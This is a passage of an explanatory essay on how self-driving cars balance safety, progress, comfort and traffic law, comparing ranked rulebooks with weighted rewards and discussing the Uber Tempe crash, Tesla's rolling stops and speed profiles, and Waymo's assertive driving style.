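In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested how well a rulebook agrees with people. Nineteen rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, so they sorted theirs into groups and ranked the groups. They then used a dataset of 92 traffic scenarios in which people had said which of two trajectories they preferred. The rulebook agreed with these preferences 80.9% of the time. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum to the preferences, agreed 79.1% of the time, and a random forest, a more flexible learned model, agreed 82.3% of the time. These differences are about as large as the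 variation between test runs, so ranks and weights did about equally well, though the rulebook needed no training on the preferences. Chang and colleagues had to leave out progress and comfort because of limitations in the dataset, so the test did not cover the most familiar trade-off in driving.

They also found that the best ranking depends on the situation. When several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the default ranking favoured swerving to keep a distance, while most people wanted the car to hold its course. Choosing a separate ranking for each scenario raised agreement to about 86%. Some improvement was inevitable, because they chose each ranking to fit the same preferences they used to score it. Still, the pedestrian case suggests that a fixed ranking can be as insensitive to context as fixed weights.

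### A compromise that no weights select

The mathematical case against weighted sums does not depend on how well anyone tunes them. Suppose a car can follow one of three policies, with these scores for safety and efficiency:

- cautious: (1, 0)
- compromise: (0.4, 0.4)
- hasty: (0, 1)

Suppose one driving policy scores 1 for safety and 0 for efficiency, a compromise scores 0.4 on both, and a third policy scores 0 for safety and 1 for efficiency. If safety has weight w and efficiency has weight 1 − w, their totals are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the compromise never wins. Yet neither of the other policies beats it on both measures, and many passengers would choose it. If it scored 0.6 on both, it would win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. When safety is plotted against efficiency, a compromise can lose at every weight only if it falls below the straight line between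 the two extremes.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that the car could toss a coin before each drive to choose between the cautious policy and the hasty one. Its average score would be (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the compromise on both objectives, so on this view the weighted sum correctly ruled out the compromise.

However, each drive is still extreme, and half the passengers get one with a safety score of 0. How much this matters depends on what the score measures. If it is a rescaled probability of avoiding a crash, the coin toss just adds another source of chance, and a passenger who gets in before the toss is safer than with the compromise. If it measures how much room the car leaves, the average doesn't describe any actual drive.

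A designer can also keep the weighted sum but add a feature that represents balance. Suppose safety and efficiency each have a weight of 1, and the new feature is their product on each drive, with a weight of k. The product is 0 for both extremes and 0.16 for the compromise, so the extremes still total 1 and the compromise totals 0.8 + 0.16k. The compromise scores highest when k is above 1.25. Tossing a coin between the extremes no longer helps, because either resulting drive still has a product of 0.

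This product depends on the whole drive, whereas an ordinary reward depends on a single step. Bowling and colleagues describe a general solution. Given any utility for complete histories, the reward at each step can be the change in utility from that step, and these changes add up to the right total. However, computing the reward may then require remembering everything that has happened.

The three policies don't support a strict ranking either. A ranking selects the cautious policy if safety comes first and the hasty one if efficiency comes first. It can select the compromise only if some level of safety counts as good enough.

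### Weights large enough to act as a ranking

When each rule has only finitely many levels of violation, a weighted sum can reproduce a ranking exactly. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a car has to pass a broken-down vehicle. Collision has levels 0 and 1 and a weight of 32; lack of progress has levels 0 to 6 and a weight of 4; and leaving the lane has levels 0 to 3 and a weight of 1.

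One level of lost progress adds a penalty of 4, more than the penalty of 3 for the worst lane violation. A collision adds 32, more than the worst possible result on the other two rules together, which is 6 × 4 + 3 = 27. A car that passes the obstacle but loses one level on each of the two lower-ranked rules has a total penalty of 5. Staying in lane and making little progress gives a total of 20, and a trajectory with a collision gives 48.

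Such weights grow quickly. Halder and colleagues' full planner has 12 rules, ten of them with 31 levels of violation. By their formula, the top rule's weight is 2⁵¹ (about 2.25 quadrillion) times the bottom rule's, a ratio nobody would reach by watching a car drive and adjusting the weights.

The levels also make the ranking less sensitive to tiny differences. In a strict ranking with continuous measurements, violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower one are better than violations of 3.006 and 2, because the violation of the higher rule is smaller by 0.001. Levels turn most such differences into ties, although two almost equal values can still fall into different levels. Without levels, a single number generally cannot represent a strict ranking of continuous measurements.

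Halder and colleagues compared their sum with the usual way of solving ranked problems, which optimises one rule at a time and treats each result as a hard constraint on the next step. In 1,750 traffic scenarios, the step-by-step method failed to find a solution in 51.3% of cases. In the others, it found solutions of nearly the same quality as the sum did, but took 4.9 seconds on average compared with 0.38 for the sum. This is good evidence that large weights make a ranking easier to compute, but they did not test whether ranked rules lead to better driving than ordinary tuned weights.

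The weights also match the ranking only when the outcomes are known. If the car maximises an expected score, a 1% chance of a collision lowers that score by 0.32 with the weights above, so the car would accept that chance to avoid a single level of lane violation. To preserve the ranking, the collision weight must exceed 27 divided by the smallest difference in collision probability between the available policies. If that difference is one in a million, the weight must be more than 27 million.

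### A ranking that keeps the car parked

Applying a strict ranking to probabilities has the opposite drawback of making the car too cautious. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states this ranking as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe option. A car that follows this axiom never drives if parking is perfectly safe. If parking also carries some risk, since another driver might hit the parked car, the car picks the less risky option, and progress matters only when the risks are exactly equal.

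The original rulebooks compare trajectories whose outcomes are given, so a drive with no predicted collision scores zero on the collision rule and the car can set off. That avoids the problem by leaving out the risk. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, puts the risk back and gives each rule an acceptable level of it. If q is a policy's risk of violating a rule and γ is the acceptable level, the policy is charged only for the excess:

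e = max(0, q − γ).

With a limit of one crash per million kilometres, all policies at or below the limit tie on the collision rule, and the choice between them depends on lower-ranked rules such as headway and comfort. If no policy meets the limit, the car picks one that exceeds it as little as possible. Risk can mean the average violation, the worst case, or the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Wongpiromsarn used this last measure in a simulated motorway merge. The algorithm can stop at any time and give a bound on how far its policy is from the best one, but it requires the maximum rate at which each risk can change with the policy as an input.

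The limit plays a similar role to the break-even crash rate implied by an ordinary crash penalty, except that the designer states it openly. Unlike with the penalty, once the crash rate is below the limit, reducing it further counts for nothing. A car could go from 0.1 to 0.9 crashes per million kilometres for a slightly smoother ride. One solution would be to include collision risk again as a lower-ranked rule, without a limit.

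Ignoring small differences between options, as Abouelazm and colleagues do, is a less orderly kind of tolerance. Suppose differences of up to 1 crash per million kilometres count as ties, and three policies have these crash rates:

- slow: 0
- medium: 0.6
- fast: 1.2

On speed, medium beats slow and fast beats medium, but slow beats fast on safety, so the preferences run in a circle. A procedure that filters by safety first would discard fast and then choose medium. If slow were unavailable, it would choose fast, so the car's choice would depend on an option it never takes. A fixed limit on risk cannot produce such a circle.

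Another remedy is constrained optimisation, in which the car maximises efficiency among the policies that reach a required level of safety. In the three-policy example, a required safety of 0.3 rules out the hasty policy and selects the compromise. But if the requirement applies only to average safety, the car can drive cautiously 30% of the time and hastily the other 70%. This mixture averages 0.3 for safety and 0.7 for efficiency, so it meets the requirement and is more efficient than the compromise. To exclude it, the requirement has to apply to each drive. A constrained problem may also have no solution, for example when a sudden obstacle makes every option unsafe, while a ranking with limits always gives the car something to minimise.

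### What a single reward can express

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if a method orders policies by their expected returns on several rewards, a single reward defined on the same states and actions can reproduce that order only if some weighted sum of the original rewards can. Ranking the rewards, maximising the lowest one, counting how many reach a threshold and optimising one subject to a limit on another are not equivalent to any weighted sum, so no single reward can reproduce them, except in degenerate cases such as when the rewards all agree.

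The weights of 32, 4 and 1 are consistent with this theorem because they only have to rank finitely many levels of violation. The theorem covers all policies, including those that randomise. Mixing two policies in different proportions changes the expected returns continuously, so differences in return can be too small for any fixed weight to preserve the ranking.

The theorem also sets a demanding standard, since the reward has to order every pair of policies correctly. It is much easier to make one particular policy the best. Skalse and Abate show that some reward can always do this if the policy takes a fixed action in each state, so a car that follows a rulebook in this way is optimal under some reward. They still consider the full order more important, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

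Skalse and Abate reach a similar conclusion about risk. A designer might prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 points to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra point counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward on the same states cannot in general reproduce this curve's effect. This supports the objection to the coin toss, since a designer who cares about how each drive turns out may need more than a reward for each step.

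Even when no objectives conflict, some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current step, as Abel and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). Suppose a car passes two obstacles, and the designer accepts passing both on the left or both on the right, but not one on each side. If left-left and right-right both earn the highest possible total, then left-right and right-left together earn twice that total. Neither can exceed the maximum, so both must reach it, and the reward cannot rule them out. Recording in the state which side the car took the first time solves the problem. Abel and colleagues also gave efficient algorithms that decide whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does.

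Miura (2023) showed in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. Apart from degenerate cases, a reward with several dimensions can pick out any set of policies that don't randomise, such as the pair left-left and right-right.

The five axioms that Bowling and colleagues require for a single reward concern preferences over histories instead of policies. Shakerinava and colleagues showed what happens without continuity, the axiom that a strict priority for safety violates. If preferences satisfy the other three expected-utility axioms and do not depend on past events, a list of rewards represents them, and the car compares returns on the first reward, then on the second if the first are equal, and so on. The value of an event e followed by a future τ is

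u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here r(e) is a list of rewards, and the matrix Γ(e) replaces the discount factor. The theorem does not specify how long the list must be, but two entries are enough under Safety First. The car first compares options by their probability of staying safe, then compares equally safe options by their expected reward. Shakerinava and colleagues add that optimal policies for such ranked rewards, unlike those for constrained problems, keep many convenient properties of optimal policies for a single reward.

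Both theorems assume completeness, but a rulebook with open priorities is not complete, as the incomparable trajectories b and c show. Engineers can always complete the ranking without contradicting its existing priorities, and a policy that is best under the completed ranking is also best under the original. But they then have to decide whether crossing a lane boundary is worse than passing too close to an obstacle, which the original rulebook left open.

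## Trade-offs set in cars on public roads

Companies rarely publish the rules by which their cars trade safety against comfort or speed. A few of these rules became public because a car killed someone or a regulator objected to how cars were driving.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

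| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle, then vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
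| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, with no room to steer round; the car withholds braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered people doing so. Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted no collision, so it had no collision risk to weigh against a smooth ride.

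Uber defined an emergency as any situation where preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that without this delay, false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the second, the car braked up to the two limits if that would still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, but did not brake hard just to make the crash less severe.

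Together, these rules meant that the car would never brake hard for a stationary obstacle it noticed too late, unless the obstacle moved or the car found a way round it. An emergency, by definition, already required more braking than the limits allowed, and after another second at nearly the same speed, avoiding a stationary obstacle would require even more.

Streetsblog (2018) quotes the NTSB's preliminary report, in which Uber said that it had disabled emergency braking under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". It also quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, who explained that a more cautious car slams on its brakes more often when it doesn't need to, which is safer but less comfortable for passengers. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not choose between commands from two systems.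 In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The jerk limit mattered as much as the one-second wait. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s², and the car had only 1.2 seconds left. If it had started braking at once within its limits, it would have lost about 8 mph before impact. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, at which the car would have lost about 16 mph.

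A weighted reward can also lead a car not to brake when a crash is unavoidable. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for hitting someone at any speed and 5 points for braking hard. If the crash will happen anyway, braking only adds to the total penalty. If the collision penalty is instead 25 points per mph at impact, slowing from 39 to 31 mph reduces it by 200 points, far more than the 5 points for braking. This is a practical reason to grade violations by severity, as Censi and colleagues recommend for their rulebooks.

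The one-second wait is harder to express in weights. With a penalty of 1,000 for a crash and 5 for a hard brake, a car should brake hard whenever that has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a crash. Uber's car waited no matter how likely a crash was. Weights would reproduce this only if they penalised a hard brake more than hitting a pedestrian, and presumably nobody at Uber believed a hard brake was worse. The rule made sense only if the operator could be relied on to brake.

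The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

After the crash, Uber abolished the wait and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it had lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph. It is therefore unclear how many unnecessary emergency stops the wait had prevented at the higher speed.

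### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's cars had a rule that let them break a traffic law on purpose. It belonged to Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a system that steers, accelerates and brakes under the driver's supervision. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a function called "rolling stop" let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting, provided that:

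- the function was enabled in the FSD Beta profile settings;
- the car was approaching an all-way stop;
- it was travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- it had sufficient visibility;
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

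The profiles were driving styles. Nuno Cristovao, writing for the website Not a Tesla App, described the three that Tesla introduced with version 10.3 of the software: Chill, Average and Assertive. They affected how closely the car followed other vehicles, how it accelerated and how it changed lanes, among other things. The recall report does not name the profiles that allowed rolling stops.

Rolling through at a steady 5.6 mph saves a car only about 1.25 seconds compared with braking to a halt and speeding up again, both at 2 m/s². Under Tesla's conditions, a single detected pedestrian was enough to make the car stop, whereas in a weighted sum a large enough saving of time could outweigh the pedestrian's presence. But when all seven conditions held, the legal duty to stop had no effect on the car's behaviour. The rule therefore worked like a ranked list, with other people's safety first,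 then time, then the law.

A reader can see this ordering without knowing any weights, but much of the trade-off depends on what "relevant", "near" and "sufficient" mean, and the recall report gives no numbers for those words.

Tesla discussed the function with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), on 10 and 19 January 2022, and decided on 20 January to recall 53,822 cars. A software update switched the function off. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries from it, and Insurance Journal (2022) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, as saying "there were no safety issues". According to the recall report, however, entering such an intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. The report doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars had made, so the absence of known crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

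A year after the function was switched off, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because FSD Beta could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023). NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour again included failing to come to a complete stop.

### Speed profiles from Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla's later profiles give drivers less direct control over speed. An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, describes three profiles, Chill, Standard and Hurry, and a separate setting for the percentage by which the car could exceed the speed limit. The release notes collected in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* list two new profiles, a slower one called Sloth and a faster one called Mad Max. The scroll wheel, which had adjusted the maximum speed, now changed the profile.

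A newer edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes the five profiles as follows:

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit | |
| Chill | | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes |

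Only the description of Sloth mentions the speed limit. The manual adds that the car takes into account posted limits, the speed of surrounding traffic and historical data from other Teslas. If Tesla drivers usually speed on a road, that can influence how fast the next car goes there.

The profiles have an order but no published numbers, and each combines speed with willingness to change lanes. No setting lets a driver stay in one lane at exactly the limit. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. A profile's behaviour can also change considerably between software updates. Owners often take over because the speed is wrong, and they pay any speeding fines. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, nevertheless ruled out bringing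 back the maximum speed setting, which he called an "anti pattern". Tesla wants to train the system to suit each driver's preferences instead. That will be difficult if the system infers those preferences from how people drive, because people often want to be driven differently from the way they drive themselves.

NHTSA asked Tesla about its "Mad Max" driver assistance mode in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes the agency as saying that the human driver is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

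Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened a broader investigation of about 2.9 million cars. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the incidents involved running red lights or moving into lanes for oncoming traffic. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seemed to stop completely before driving into the intersection.

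The car might have misread the signal, or it might have recognised a red light and gone anyway. GIGAFLOW's designers had worried about the second possibility, since a car that discounts future reward has an incentive to run a long red light. A witness could not tell the two apart, but Tesla's answers to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) could help. For each crash, NHTSA asks what signal the system perceived, whether that was accurate and what the system planned to do. If the system perceived a red light and planned to drive on, the fault would lie in how it chose its action. None of the letter's eleven requests mentions speed profiles or the objectives used in training.

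When it sent that letter in December 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports from its compulsory crash-reporting scheme and four media reports. Jain (2026) reports in *Tesla Buys Time On FSD Probe* that NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to review 8,313 potential violations. Tesla found these with keyword searches that also return many unrelated items, so the figure is not a count of actual violations.

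Speeding is also an issue with Tesla's robotaxis, where it is harder for the regulator to hold a driver responsible. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition that alleges these cars speed past schools. NHTSA's summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

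Version 15 of FSD, which reached its first users in November 2026, adjusts speed more naturally in school zones, according to Tesla's announcement. The announcement, reposted by 纯电星球News (2026) as *特斯拉FSD v15开始推送，安全关键场景处理能力提升25倍*, also lists slowing down for speed cameras as a new ability. A car that always kept to the limit would not need this ability, which suggests that the car is at least partly avoiding fines. Knox and colleagues considered fines among the costs of lawbreaking when they tried to price a drive in money.

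Tesla also reports a 25-fold improvement in handling safety-critical situations. Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, notes that the company gave no baseline, so readers cannot tell from the figure how often drivers still have to intervene.

### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Alphabet's Waymo runs robotaxis without drivers, so the company chooses their driving style. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, says Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He calls this necessary to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because vehicles that are too passive disrupt traffic. One pedestrian described a Waymo that accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles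 need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with the Journal's reporter, opens with a list that includes abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

Ludwick's argument concerns other road users as well as passengers. A car that waits too long for a gap delays everyone behind it, so a car that is courteous in Sun and colleagues' sense might also have reason to be bolder. His account does not establish that Waymo changed any weights. Better predictions of other drivers could have been enough to make its cars bolder, as with the simulated car of Sadigh and colleagues. Waymo could also have put a higher value on progress or reduced its cars' safety margins.

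Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* cites a reinsurer's finding that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than cars driven by people. Compared with modern cars that have advanced driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These figures cover the fleet's whole record, so judging the more assertive style would require comparing claims from before and after the change on similar streets.

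Insurance claims also miss dangerous behaviour that causes no damage. MotorBiscuit, a motoring website, reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations in which Waymos drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the company said a software update could fix the problem. MotorBiscuit does not give the number of buses the cars had encountered or link the violations to the new style. The cars might have failed to recognise a bus's stop sign.

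### Driving learned by imitation

Uber's engineers could delete the one-second wait, and Tesla could switch off rolling stops, but a trade-off that a network has learned from recordings of human drivers is harder to find and remove.

In its simplest form, imitation training adjusts a network to make the recorded human actions as probable as possible. It maximises

Σ log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over recorded situations s and the actions a that people took in them. The training has an objective, but this objective contains no features for collisions, delay or comfort. If people merged ahead in 70% of the recordings of a certain kind of gap, a perfectly trained network merges ahead 70% of the time. A maximiser with fixed weights would choose the same manoeuvre every time, except in a tie.

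The network also copies behaviour that nobody would put in a reward. If most recorded drivers roll through stop signs, the car will too, and regulators will have no written list of the conditions under which it does so. To get full stops, engineers have to select different recordings, penalise rolling in later training or add a separate rule.

One can still treat such a network as the noisy maximiser of the maximum-entropy model, with log π(a | s) as the reward. But like the earlier reward of +1 for whatever a policy already did, this reward doesn't explain the network's behaviour. Weights estimated from the network's driving would describe a pattern it learned from human drivers, perhaps many people with different priorities.

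Many developers add reinforcement learning after imitation. A common method rewards good outcomes but also penalises the network for moving away from the imitating policy, π₀. It maximises

E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where R is the return, KL measures how far the new policy π has moved from π₀, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy gives each trajectory a probability

π(ξ) ∝ π₀(ξ) · exp(R(ξ)/β).

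This is the maximum-entropy formula with human habits as its starting point. In the earlier merge with penalties of 10 and 1, merging ahead returns −6 and merging behind −5. If the imitating policy merges ahead 70% of the time, the new policy does so 68% of the time with β = 10, 46% with β = 1 and less than 2% with β = 0.2. As β falls, the network gradually shifts from imitating human drivers to nearly maximising reward, and β affects the car's driving as much as the proximity penalty does. A manoeuvre that the imitating policy would never make still has zero probability, whatever its reward.

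Tesla's public descriptions include several of these elements but few details. *特斯拉FSD V15首批推送* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes FSD as an end-to-end network, meaning roughly that one trained system covers the whole task from camera images to driving. Near the start and end of a trip, version 15 also chooses its route with a model trained on the preferences of drivers in Tesla's fleet, and Tesla plans to extend this to whole journeys. The model learns trade-offs from drivers' choices, so nobody has to decide how many extra minutes a quieter street is worth.

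Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics*, from October 2026, lists reinforcement learning among the improvements to version 14 on Tesla's newer computers. Cars with older computers received these improvements by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce what another does, so they run a network that imitates one shaped by reinforcement learning. The notes do not describe the reward. If Tesla changed it, the older cars would drive differently only after the company had retrained the newer network and distilled it again. The older cars are therefore a poor example of a robot that consults its objective as it drives, whether or not a policy trained on reward pursues reward.

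Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, uses the same vision encoder as version 15. The encoder, which Tesla trained on millions of internet videos, turns camera images into a form the rest of the network can use. It does not rank possible actions, so sharing it does not give the car and the robot the same aims. Those depend on how Tesla trains the parts that choose actions. If a general-purpose robot learns a household task purely by copying people, its training sets no explicit penalty for a broken plate or a wasted minute, and its owner would have to infer one from the robot's behaviour.

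In 2017, when Huang and colleagues made their claim about most robots, they used a simulated car whose planner had five known weights. The claim is still literally true of such planners. For a network trained only on human recordings, the claim is informative only if a few weights also predict what the network does in new traffic. If reinforcement learning is added, even a published reward would explain only part of the network's behaviour, which would also depend on the people it had copied and on how far training had let it depart from their driving.
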